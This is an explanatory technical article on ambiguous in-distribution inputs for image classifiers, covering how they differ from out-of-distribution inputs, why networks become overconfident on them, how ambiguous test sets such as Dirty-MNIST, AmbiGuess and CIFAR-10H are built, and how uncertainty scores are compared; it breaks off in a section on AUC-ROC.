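# Ambiguous in-distribution inputs: how classifiers are trained and tested to be uncertain about them

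## What makes an input ambiguous, and how that differs from being out of distribution

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a scanned digit, and chooses a label for it from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which return a softmax output. This is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each class, that add up to one, so people can read them as probabilities. For a tidy handwritten 5, a digit classifier might give 0.98 to "5", 0.01 to "6" and the remaining 0.01 to the other eight digits together.

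A classifier should be nearly certain about a tidy 5. But some people write a 5 whose lower curve almost closes into a loop, and nobody can tell from the ink alone whether they meant a 5 or a 6. This input is ambiguous because it has no single right label, even though it is exactly the kind of input the classifier is meant to read. Ideally, the softmax output would be divided between "5" and "6", but standard training often yields a network that gives nearly all the probability to one of them.

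An input can also be unrelated to the task, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Ambiguous and unrelated inputs both call for caution, and they are easy to confuse because both can produce an output that looks uncertain, but they have different causes and remedies.

### A definition, and a grid

The true label distribution, p(y|x), is the probability that y is the right label given the input x. For the odd-looking 5, we could find it by collecting every image that looks just like it and asking each writer which digit they meant. If 60% said "5" and 40% said "6", p(y|x) would be 0.6 for 5 and 0.4 for 6. Nobody can run this survey, so researchers usually approximate p(y|x) with the votes of several annotators. The network's softmax output is also an estimate of p(y|x).

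Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if and only if p(y|x) is above zero for more than one class. Taken literally, this includes an image that only one writer in ten thousand meant as a 6. Ambiguity comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off. Singla, Murali and colleagues, in *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation*, include a second condition in their definition, that the input lies within the training distribution, from which the training set is sampled. With both conditions, an input x is ambiguous when the training distribution produces inputs like x with reasonable probability and p(y|x) spreads over two or more classes. Whether an input meets this definition does not depend on any classifier.

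An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would practically never produce. Singla and colleagues divide these in two. A near-OOD input belongs to a class absent from training but resembles the training data, like an 8 in front of a classifier that knows only the digits 0 to 6. A far-OOD input comes from a quite different kind of data, like the shoe. Crossing familiarity with clarity of label gives this grid:

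| | Clear label | Contested label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | a tidy 5 (an ordinary input) | a 5 that looks like a 6 (an ambiguous input) |
| Unfamiliar, near-OOD | an 8, for a classifier of digits 0 to 6 | no meaningful entry |
| Unfamiliar, far-OOD | a shoe, for a digit classifier | no meaningful entry |

A person can easily name the 8 and the shoe, but neither name is on the classifier's list of classes. In other cases, the correct name is on the list. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a Roman numeral four. Its label is plainly "4", but a network trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for predicting that label.

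The two empty cells follow from the definition of conditional probability, p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the input under the training distribution and p(x,y) is the probability of the input together with the label. If the training distribution contains only handwritten digits, both are zero for a shoe, and zero divided by zero is undefined. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) conclude that ambiguity between classes is meaningful only in-distribution. The training distribution does not determine whether the shoe is more of a 5 or more of a 6. The softmax function always returns an output, but Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that for such inputs the output is fairly arbitrary. Networks trained on the same data can give the same garment a confident output, a flat one, or anything in between.

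### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty about a label, which remains however much training data one adds, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge and shrinks as relevant data comes in. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain that uncertainty is aleatoric when several answers are possible and epistemic when several models fit the training data but disagree about the new input.

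More data cannot settle whether the odd-looking 5 is a "5" or a "6", because the extra data would contain more such shapes, some labelled "5" and others "6". The network would estimate the 60/40 split more accurately, but the split would remain. Real datasets rarely contain the same image twice, so a network has to learn the split from similar images. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that different labels on identical inputs prove that aleatoric uncertainty is present, and that typical models also estimate it as high when labels vary among almost identical inputs. That estimate is reasonable as long as p(y|x) changes little between nearly identical images.

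Ambiguous inputs therefore carry high aleatoric uncertainty, and OOD inputs high epistemic uncertainty, but an ambiguous digit of a kind that is rare in the training set has both. A single softmax output also does not reveal which kind of uncertainty is present. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that in a two-class problem, an output of 0.5 may mean that the data are ambiguous or that evidence is lacking. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize many OOD detectors for treating high uncertainty as if it meant that an input is out of distribution. Such a detector will reject the odd-looking 5 along with the shoe, and Li and colleagues argue that a larger network or training set does not fix this.

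### Where ambiguity comes from

The most common source of ambiguity is probably missing information. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a partly covered image of a two-digit number, where the visible part fits 41 and 11 equally well. Blur and low resolution have the same effect. People disagree about some of the ships and birds in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, though they would be unlikely to disagree if they saw the real ship or bird. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) adds that images are often ambiguous when the object is small, partly hidden or surrounded by other objects.

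An input can be ambiguous because the classes overlap, even when the image has lost no detail. Many people's 1 looks like other people's 7, and even the original sheet of paper would not show which digit the writer intended.

In other cases, the ambiguity comes from what the annotator is asked rather than from the picture. ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in a thousand classes, allows one label per image. Mucsányi and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph labeled "desk", but "screen", "monitor" and "coffee mug" are also classes, and all of these are clearly visible. An annotator who may choose only one label has to choose arbitrarily.

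Inputs can also be ambiguous because the categories themselves have vague boundaries. If the task is to sort portraits into "young" and "not young", annotators may see every detail of a forty-year-old man's face and still disagree, because they draw the line in different places. A sharper photograph would do little to settle this, though it would resolve many of the ships in CIFAR-10. Emotion categories are similarly vague. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses FERPlus, a set of face photographs with emotion labels from several annotators, and measures how ambiguous a face is by how much the annotators disagree.

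### Four things that are not ambiguity

A wrong label is a mistake by whoever labelled the data. If someone labels a clear 5 as a 3, p(3|x) is still zero, so Weiss and colleagues distinguish mislabelled inputs from ambiguous ones. But a single odd label on an image looks the same in both cases. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports high uncertainty both for an ImageNet picture with a wrong label, involving a cowboy boot and a cowboy hat, and for an ambiguous picture of a Siamese cat, and classes both as aleatoric. That is defensible if the only question is whether the label is predictable. The cases still differ, because a second annotator would correct the wrong label but might well disagree with the first annotator about the cat.

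Ambiguous inputs are not the same as misclassified ones, because a network can classify an ambiguous input correctly. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 photograph officially labelled "dog" that some human judges took for a bird or a frog. A classifier trained by evidential deep learning, a method meant to improve uncertainty estimates, correctly answered "dog" but was far more confident than the human votes warranted. A test that counts only errors would score this as a success. Networks also regularly misclassify clear images.

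Some inputs are hard for a classifier even though their correct label is clear. The same 2025 work on vision-language models includes an unusual-looking wooden spoon, which the classifier labelled correctly but with high uncertainty. People would agree that it is a spoon, but it looks unlike a typical one, so training on more pictures of odd spoons would help.

Ambiguous inputs are often confused with inputs close to a classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where its top choice changes from one class to another. Singla and colleagues speak of ambiguous samples "that lie close to the decision boundary". Others use the word for a property of the model rather than the input: the ambiguity score in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) measures how close together the probabilities of a model's top two classes are. Weiss and colleagues object that the boundary belongs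 to one particular network and may run through the wrong place. A well-trained classifier's boundary should pass through the region of ambiguous inputs. If it passes to one side, the inputs between the boundary and that region are clear ones that the network misclassifies. Extra training data from that strip would improve the classifier, but extra data from the ambiguous region might not.

They also tested how well a network's uncertainty identifies ambiguous inputs. They ran an off-the-shelf digit classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and inspected the 300 with the highest predicted entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax output is spread. Only 18 seemed even potentially ambiguous. The other 282 were either not valid digits or ordinary digits on which the network was uncertain. The exact ratio, about 1 in 17, means little because it comes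 from one classifier and the subjective judgement of three researchers. But even if the count of 18 is well off, most of the 300 would still not be ambiguous. The test does not show how many ambiguous digits had low predicted entropy, since those would not have been among the 300.

### Why networks are overconfident on ambiguous inputs

The usual training objective is not to blame, at least not in principle. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Suppose that images like our odd-looking 5 carry the label "5" in 60% of cases and "6" in 40%, and that the network gives "5" the probability q and "6" the rest. The average loss on such images is

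−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The average cross-entropy is 0.67 at q = 0.6 (with natural logarithms) and 1.85 at q = 0.99, where the 40% of images labeled "6" each incur a large loss. The minimum is at exactly q = 0.6. Likewise, for any number of classes, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals p(y|x). Hard labels, which name only one class, are therefore harmless given unlimited data, because their proportions supply the information that each single label leaves out.

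Real training sets are finite, and each image has one label. For an image labelled "5", the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network assigns to "5". This loss falls to zero as q approaches 1. A network flexible enough to treat this image separately from its neighbours can lower its loss by becoming certain of the image's label, and it can do the same for a nearly identical image labelled "6".

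In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Classification error on the training set reaches zero once the right class scores highest for every image, but the loss is still positive, so the optimiser keeps reducing it by enlarging the network's weights. The loss would reach zero only with infinitely large weights. On test images, the softmax outputs grew steadily more peaked, whether the classification was right or wrong. After the 150th pass through the data, the average test loss rose markedly, entirely because of misclassified images.

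Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, trained another image network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities. On the training images, the highest logit averaged 14.6 and the runner-up 0.4. That gap corresponds to odds of about 1.5 million to one in favor of the top class over the runner-up, even though people disagree about what some CIFAR-10 images show.

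Their theory explains what this does where classes overlap. Suppose one class is spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and another from 0.6 to 1.6. Between 0.6 and 1, the correct probability is one half for each class, and the training points have a mixture of both labels. If a network fits every one of these points and its scores change little close to each one, it will be nearly certain that a new input close to a training point has the same label as that point. Its prediction can therefore switch from near certainty in one class to near certainty in the other between neighbouring training points.

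The standard fix is temperature scaling, which softens the outputs by dividing all logits by a single number after training. It fails on ambiguous inputs when the network has fit its hard labels by giving the labelled class a large lead and leaving all the others roughly level. Softening then moves probability to all the other classes alike, so the output drifts towards an even spread over every class rather than an even split between the two plausible ones. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for a fixed amount of overlap and a growing number of classes, such a network ends up no better than random guessing, even if an oracle that knows p(y|x) picks the temperature.

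The theorem is about networks that fit their training labels completely, which not every network does. Chidambaram and Ge cite a 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues, which found that newer architectures can be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. But calibration is averaged over all inputs, and ambiguous ones may be too few to affect the average. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) provides more direct evidence that the labels matter. It compares a network trained on single labels with one trained on the distribution of labels that human annotators gave. The single-label network's average confidence far exceeded its accuracy, while the other network could have rather low confidence on images that it classified correctly.

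### What each case calls for

Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image shows a kind of implant that hardly occurs in the training set, the input is OOD. A doctor who recognises the implant can label the image and add it to the training set, so that the next image of such an implant is no longer OOD. If the image is of the usual kind but does not contain enough information to tell whether the patient has cancer, it is ambiguous, and adding it to the training set would help very little. The useful output is then a probability that reflects this uncertainty, which the patient can use to decide about further tests.

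Confusing ambiguous inputs with out-of-distribution ones wastes labelling effort. In active learning, a program repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples that should help a network most and asks a person to label them. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues set up a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones from Dirty-MNIST, a dataset they had made. When the program picked the digits with the most evenly spread softmax output, it kept choosing ambiguous ones, and the network's accuracy peaked at about 50%. When it picked the digits least like those already in the training set, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels. They chose this extreme mixture to bring out the effect. On ordinary MNIST, both strategies reached 90%, but the softmax strategy needed 245 labels and the other needed 160.

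Overconfidence also leads to worse decisions. Mucsányi and colleagues give illustrative penalties for a diagnostic system: 10 for telling a sick person that they are healthy, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for referring the case to a doctor. Referral then has the lowest expected penalty whenever the probability of disease is between 5% and 50%. Suppose a scan is ambiguous and the true probability is 30%. If the classifier outputs 30%, the system refers the case to a doctor, for a penalty of 0.5. If the classifier is overconfident and outputs 1%, the system tells the patient that they are healthy, for an expected penalty of 3.

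An OOD input may need more training data, or a new class if a classifier whose classes stop at 6 keeps receiving 8s. The remedy for an ambiguous input depends on the source of the ambiguity. Weiss and Tonella note that the only practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty is to get a better input, and a system that serves customers can ask for one, such as a closer photograph. A second opinion helps when the other person has information besides the image, such as the patient's history. The face-reading system in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing* accordingly defers ambiguous faces and rejects OOD inputs. Neither an expert nor a better camera will produce a single right label for the photograph of the desk, so the sensible answer is to list the desk, the monitor and the mug.

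## Where ambiguous test inputs come from

To measure how well a program detects ambiguous inputs, researchers need a test set with the ambiguous ones already marked. They have built such sets by generating images that are ambiguous by design, collecting labels for the same image from many people, or marking the images on which an existing network is least certain. These methods can pick out quite different images, so a program that scores well on one test set may not score well on another.

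### Images generated to be ambiguous

MNIST has few clearly ambiguous digits, so Mukhoti and colleagues generated the ambiguous half of Dirty-MNIST with a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder network that turns a code back into an image. In a variational autoencoder, points between the codes of real images mostly decode to plausible images too. If z₅ is the code of a 5 and z₆ the code of a 6, the decoder can turn the blend 0.5z₅ + 0.5z₆ into a single shape with features of both digits. Averaging the two images pixel by pixel would show two faint, overlapping digits.

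Many blends come out as clear digits or meaningless scrawls, so Mukhoti and colleagues sorted them with an ensemble of ready-made digit classifiers. They threw out images for which the classifiers' predictions conflicted, treating them as junk, and then chose images from each class to keep a wide range of predicted entropies. They drew several labels for each image at random from the ensemble's softmax output, for example with probability 0.6 for "5" and 0.4 for "6". This gave them 60,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images, which they named Ambiguous-MNIST. Dirty-MNIST combines these with the same number of ordinary MNIST digits, for a total of 120,000 training and 20,000 test images.

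Classifiers helped to choose the images on which researchers then test classifiers. Weiss and colleagues call this circular, because the images may be unusually easy for a detector that resembles the selection method and unusually hard for a different one. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the original ensemble and trained new networks, which also had high entropy on the ambiguous digits, so it is unlikely that the images have high entropy only for the networks that selected them. Retraining does not remove the advantage for detectors based on softmax entropy, since entropy was part of the selection.

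Weiss and colleagues also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images have labels that name only one digit. Chance may explain some of these, since several labels drawn from a 90/10 split can easily all be the same. The dataset probably also contains fewer distinct images than its reported size, because each image received several labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) removed 1,392 duplicates when preparing Ambiguous-MNIST for relabelling, which left 10,608 unique images.

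They then asked people to label a sample of these images and a sample of ordinary MNIST. At least one annotator disagreed or was unsure on 80.5% of the synthetic digits, against 39.6% of the ordinary ones, so the synthetic digits are more ambiguous to people. But for about a third of the synthetic digits, the annotators' favourite digit differed from the one that the ensemble had rated most probable, compared with about 3% for ordinary MNIST. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because a vote or two can change the favourite when an image is close to an even split between, say, 5 and 6. A third is still a lot, though, so the synthetic probabilities are a poor substitute for human ones.

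To avoid the circularity, Weiss and colleagues designed a generator, AmbiGuess, that uses neither the classifier under test nor any uncertainty score. The main difficulty is that an ordinary autoencoder mixes the codes of all ten digits together. In one they examined, the straight line from the 0s to the 7s ran through the 4s, so a blend of a 0 and a 7 could come out as a clear 4. They therefore trained separate autoencoders for each pair of classes.

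Each of these autoencoders has a third network, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the codes of real images from points drawn from a distribution chosen in advance. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't distinguish from those points, so its codes gradually come to match that distribution. With two-dimensional codes, for instance, one class can be centred on (−3, 0) and the other on (3, 0). Few real images then have codes near (0, 0), and decoding a point from this gap tends to produce an image that mixes the two classes.

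The discriminator also provides the label probabilities. For a code z and a class c, its output D(z,c) approximates how likely the code is under that class. If both classes are equally common, the probability of the class c₁ rather than c₂ is

D(z,c₁) / (D(z,c₁) + D(z,c₂)).

Outputs of 0.3 and 0.2 would thus give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

To choose images, AmbiGuess divides the gap into a grid, computes these probabilities at the centre of each cell, and drops cells where the two probabilities are too far apart. It samples more often from the remaining cells where a small step in the code changes the image a lot, since sampling evenly would produce many near-copies. A last filter removes any image whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.25 in the test set or 0.4 in the training set, so the most uneven split allowed is 62.5/37.5 for test images and 70/30 for training images.

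Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for every pair of classes, or 900 for ten classes, and discarded those whose codes had not settled into the intended pattern. They did this for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. Each resulting dataset has 20,000 training and 10,000 test images.

As a check, they trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess images. The classifiers' top two classes were the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous test digits and 87% of the ambiguous fashion images. This is limited evidence that the images are ambiguous, because the classifiers had learned from images and labels produced by the same generator. Classifiers trained only on ordinary images picked out the intended pair for just 32% of the digits and 14% of the fashion images. The generated images were unfamiliar to these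 classifiers as well as ambiguous. A synthetic image is therefore ambiguous and in-distribution only for a classifier trained on similar images, and testing other classifiers on it partly measures OOD detection.

The authors also looked through 300 randomly chosen images from each dataset and judged only a few of the digits to be bad. Good ones included an 8 that could also be a 3, and a 0 whose top doubled as the horizontal bar of a 7. A cross between a 1 and a 4 was borderline because someone who knew the intended pair could find both digits in it, but others might not see a digit at all. One clear failure was an obvious 0 with a barely visible slanted line inside it, which was enough for the discriminator to give "1" a high probability.

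A more basic problem with the fashion images, which the authors acknowledge, is that most pairs of classes cannot be realistically ambiguous. No photograph leaves people unsure whether it shows a shoe or a bag. AmbiGuess can produce such an image by fading the tip of the shoe and the lower corners of the bag, and most of the fashion images the authors reviewed were overlays like this. Others mostly showed one item, such as a plain ankle boot. A detector that flags a shoe-bag image may deserve credit for detecting a contested label, but the normal source of fashion photographs would almost never produce that image. Only the authors judged the images, and they leave a larger experiment with human annotators to future work.

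### Images on which people disagree

The alternative is to ask people what real images show. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected such answers for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and published them as CIFAR-10H. FERPlus provides the same kind of data for faces.

More recent datasets combine generated images with human votes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) built variMNIST by generating digits that neural networks were uncertain about or disagreed on, then asking people to decide which digit each image showed. Pavlovic and colleagues similarly had people relabel Ambiguous-MNIST.

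| Dataset | Images | Votes per image | What annotators answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 photographs | 51 | one of ten classes |
| FERPlus, test part | 3,572 faces | 3 to 10 | one of eight emotions |
| variMNIST | 19,943 generated digits | about 6 | one of ten digits |
| Relabelled MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST | samples of both | about 6 | yes, no or unsure for each digit |

Votes become a measure of ambiguity through their entropy. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use the formula

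H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose class i. A class without votes contributes nothing. Dividing by log K keeps the result between 0, when everyone agrees, and 1, when the votes are spread evenly over all classes. If seven annotators see surprise in a face and three see fear, H is 0.29 with the eight emotions of FERPlus. An even split between two emotions gives 0.33. Values near 1 would require people to be split over all eight emotions, so even a highly ambiguous face usually has a score in the lower half of the scale.

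Researchers still have to decide how much entropy makes an image ambiguous. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing* counts the faces with the highest vote entropy as ambiguous, and tries cut-offs from the top 20% to the top 50%. The simplest rule, that any disagreement counts, would include far too many images. Singh and Pakrashi report that annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of CIFAR-10H and 28.0% of FERPlus, but some disagreement can come from mistakes. If each annotator presses the wrong key once in a hundred images, a perfectly clear photograph with 51 annotators has a 40% chance of at least one wrong vote. Such mistakes have little effect on entropy. A single stray vote out of 51 gives an entropy of 0.04, while an even split between two of the ten classes gives 0.30.

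Carelessness is a problem in these experiments. The variMNIST study recruited 400 people for 500 trials each, including check trials to catch inattentive participants, and excluded 154 people, more than a third. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 annotators online, gave each about 70 images, and dropped anyone who failed even one of three check images. Such checks catch people who are careless throughout, but attentive people will still make occasional mistakes.

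Some evidence suggests that most of the disagreement is genuine, since random slips would be scattered over all the classes. Singh and Pakrashi found that when annotators disagreed about a CIFAR-10 photograph, the second most common label was usually a related animal or object, such as a horse for a deer or a dog for a cat. On FERPlus, sadness and contempt were often paired with a neutral expression.

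Having too few votes causes the opposite error, making an ambiguous image look ordinary. Take the odd-looking digit that 60% of people would read as a 5 and 40% as a 6. Three annotators will all give the same answer 28% of the time, six about 5% of the time, and ten less than 1% of the time. Milder ambiguity is harder to catch. If only one person in ten would say "6", six annotators will all agree more than half the time. This matters for FERPlus, where some faces have as few as three votes. Screening out careless annotators also makes the error more likely because it leaves fewer votes. In variMNIST, exclusions reduced the planned ten votes per image to about six.

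The way researchers ask the question also affects how much disagreement they find. An annotator who has to choose a single digit cannot express doubt, so ambiguity shows up only if annotators choose different digits. Pavlovic and colleagues asked about each digit separately and allowed "unsure" as an answer, partly because people who may tick several options tend to stop at the first plausible one. With this format, a single annotator can indicate ambiguity. Someone who answers "yes" for 5 and "unsure" for 6 contributes one half to each digit if both answers have full weight, or two thirds and one third if "unsure" has half weight. This sensitivity to doubt is probably one reason Pavlovic and colleagues found some variation on almost 40% of their ordinary MNIST digits.

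Viewing conditions can have a similar effect. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), participants saw each generated face for 200 milliseconds before choosing one of six expressions. Some of their disagreement might well disappear if they could look longer.

Even careful annotators may disagree because they lack knowledge. Weiss and colleagues equate human ambiguity with true ambiguity only in simple domains, where people know the subject perfectly. Diagnosing skin lesions, unlike reading digits, is not such a domain. If a layperson and a dermatologist disagree about a mole, the photograph may be perfectly clear to anyone with the right training. A useful test set would need votes from several specialists on each image, and such votes are expensive and often unpublished. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*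 (2026) uses a public collection of skin images that does not include the individual readers' votes, so it simulates annotators who confuse diagnoses about as often as real dermatologists do. Simulated votes may match the overall amount of disagreement, but they cannot show that real doctors disagreed about any particular lesion.

The same work also uses DermaMNIST, a version of the skin-lesion collection HAM10000 with the images shrunk to a very small size. Shrinking removes visual detail and can make the diagnosis more uncertain. A lesion can therefore be ambiguous in DermaMNIST but clear in the original photograph, so votes on one version are not enough to determine whether the other is ambiguous.

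### Images on which a model is uncertain

Singla and colleagues had no labels showing which images were ambiguous, so they used a classifier to identify them. They used MC Dropout, which runs one network several times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and averages the softmax outputs. They ranked the test images by the entropy of these averaged predictions and treated the 5 to 10% with the highest entropy as ambiguous and the rest as ordinary.

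Their supplement describes the selection for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, slightly differently. The task included sorting faces into "young" and "not young", and they wanted middle-aged people who are arguably neither. To find them, they used MC Dropout's estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over 50 runs. This may be the same procedure, since they regard predicted entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, or it may be a different score, because one can estimate the aleatoric part separately from the total entropy.

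The approach takes little effort and works on any dataset, and its images are real ones from the ordinary test set, unlike the shoe-bags of AmbiGuess. But the test measures how closely a detector agrees with MC Dropout, so a detector that copied MC Dropout's entropy, mistakes included, would get a perfect score. A detector given the true p(y|x) for every image would lose points where MC Dropout is wrong. If MC Dropout is confident about a digit that people would read either way, the digit counts as ordinary, and the detector loses points for flagging it. The detector also loses points for being certain about a clear but unusual digit if MC Dropout is uncertain about it, because that digit counts as ambiguous.

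The same circularity undermines a supporting observation by Singla and colleagues. They note that their baseline classifier also had clearly higher entropy on the selected images than on the rest, and take this as a sign that entropy correctly captures aleatoric uncertainty. But two networks trained on the same data can easily have high entropy on the same images, whether or not those images are ambiguous.

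How much this matters depends on how closely a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi measured this for eight image classifiers of three types. The rank correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. On half of the CIFAR-10H photographs, all eight classifiers predicted the same class while the human annotators were divided. This figure exaggerates the mismatch because a single stray vote counts as division, but the correlations are less sensitive to stray votes. Singh and Pakrashi did not test MC Dropout, and an ensemble in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing* did better on FERPlus, with a correlation of 0.66. Even so, the images a model is most uncertain about will include many that people find clear, as Weiss and colleagues saw when they inspected the highest-entropy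 digits of MNIST.

MC Dropout's marks may not even be very stable. Singla and colleagues also tested MC Dropout in their comparison. If they had used the same network and score for both marking and testing, practically every marked image would have ranked above every unmarked one. The AUC-ROC, the probability that a random marked image gets a higher score than a random unmarked one, would have been close to 1. Instead, it was between 0.73 and 0.87 on the four datasets. So the marks must have come from a different network or a different score, and this change was enough to reorder the images considerably.

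A fixed percentage also doesn't depend on how much ambiguity a dataset contains. One of the four tasks was to distinguish cats from dogs in close-up portraits. Singla and colleagues describe these classes as well separated, and their baseline classifier was right on 99.4% of the test images. The rule still marks 5 to 10% of the portraits as ambiguous, and most of those are probably just cats and dogs that look a little unusual.

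On Dirty-MNIST, the selection seems to make the opposite error and count ambiguous digits as ordinary. About half of the test digits are synthetic ones that Mukhoti and colleagues made to be ambiguous, but Singla and colleagues mention no exception for this dataset when they describe their selection. If only the top 10% of the test set counts as ambiguous, at least four out of five synthetic digits are counted as ordinary. Many of the synthetic digits are clear, as the single-digit labels on 37% of them suggest. But about two thirds of the rest would still be wrongly counted as ordinary, and a detector would score lower for ranking them above the digits marked as ambiguous.

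## Scoring uncertainty and measuring detection: predicted entropy and AUC-ROC

A program that looks for ambiguous inputs first turns each softmax output into a single score, which should be high when the label is contested. Researchers then compare the scores of inputs marked as ambiguous with those of ordinary inputs. There are several scores and several ways to compare them, and the choice can change which method looks best.

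### Entropy, maximum probability and energy

The usual score for ambiguity is the predicted entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. This is the formula used for annotators' votes, but usually without the division by log K. With natural logarithms it runs from 0 for a certain prediction to log K for a uniform one. A simpler score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the pᵢ, where a low value means uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella also list the gap between the two largest probabilities. For a classifier with ten classes, the three scores look like this:

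| Softmax output | Predicted entropy | Maximum probability | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tidy 5: 0.98, 0.01, and 0.01 shared by the rest | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| two-way tie: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6, and 0.4 shared evenly by the other nine | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| uniform: 0.1 each | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Entropy and maximum probability rank the two middle outputs differently. The tie has the lower maximum, which makes it the more uncertain of the two by that score, but its entropy is less than half as high. Entropy grows with the number of classes that share the probability, while the maximum depends only on the most likely class. For a digit that is equally likely to be a 5 or a 6, the tie is the right output, but an entropy-based detector will rank it as less uncertain than any digit on which the network spreads 40% of its probability thinly over the other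 classes. The gap score rates the tie as maximally uncertain, but it gives a uniform output the same score. With only two classes, all three scores rank inputs in the same order, because the larger probability determines the smaller one.

The energy score uses the logits instead of the softmax output. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

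E = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ/T),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i and T is a constant, here 1. Training tends to push the energy of familiar inputs down, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E plus the largest logit, which means that the softmax score discards the overall height of the logits. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a maximum probability of 1.0 and an unrelated photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

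The height of the logits helps detect unfamiliar inputs but is a poor guide to ambiguity. Suppose one digit has a logit of 10 for "5" and 0 for everything else, and another has 10 for both "5" and "6". The first has an energy of −10.0 and the second −10.7, so the ambiguous digit looks slightly more familiar than the clear one. In a real network, ambiguous inputs may well have lower top logits than clear ones. Energy would then detect some of them, but because their logits are lower, not because two of the logits are equal.

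### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling by a number T gives the softmax output

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σ exp(fⱼ/T).

A T above 1 flattens the output and a T below 1 sharpens it. People normally choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled data. Changing T does not change which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same.

In a two-class problem, temperature scaling does not change the ranking by entropy either, although it changes the entropies themselves. If d is the gap between the two logits, the larger probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). For any T, a larger gap gives a larger probability and therefore a lower entropy, so the ranking depends only on the gaps.

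With more classes, changing the temperature can change the order. Suppose one digit has logits of 5 for two classes and 0 for the other eight, and another has 4 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At T = 1, their entropies are 0.85 and 0.72, so the tied digit is more uncertain. At T = 2, the entropies are 1.60 and 1.89, so the order reverses. The higher temperature moves probability to the classes with logit 0, and the second digit's entropy rises more because it has more of these classes and a smaller gap between them and its top class. Temperature scaling can therefore make a ten-class detector of ambiguous inputs better or worse.

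### AUC-ROC as a count of pairs

To test a score, researchers treat detection as a second classification problem, with ambiguous inputs as one class and ordinary inputs as the other. They flag every input whose score reaches some threshold, count how many of each kind they flagged, and repeat this for every possible threshold.

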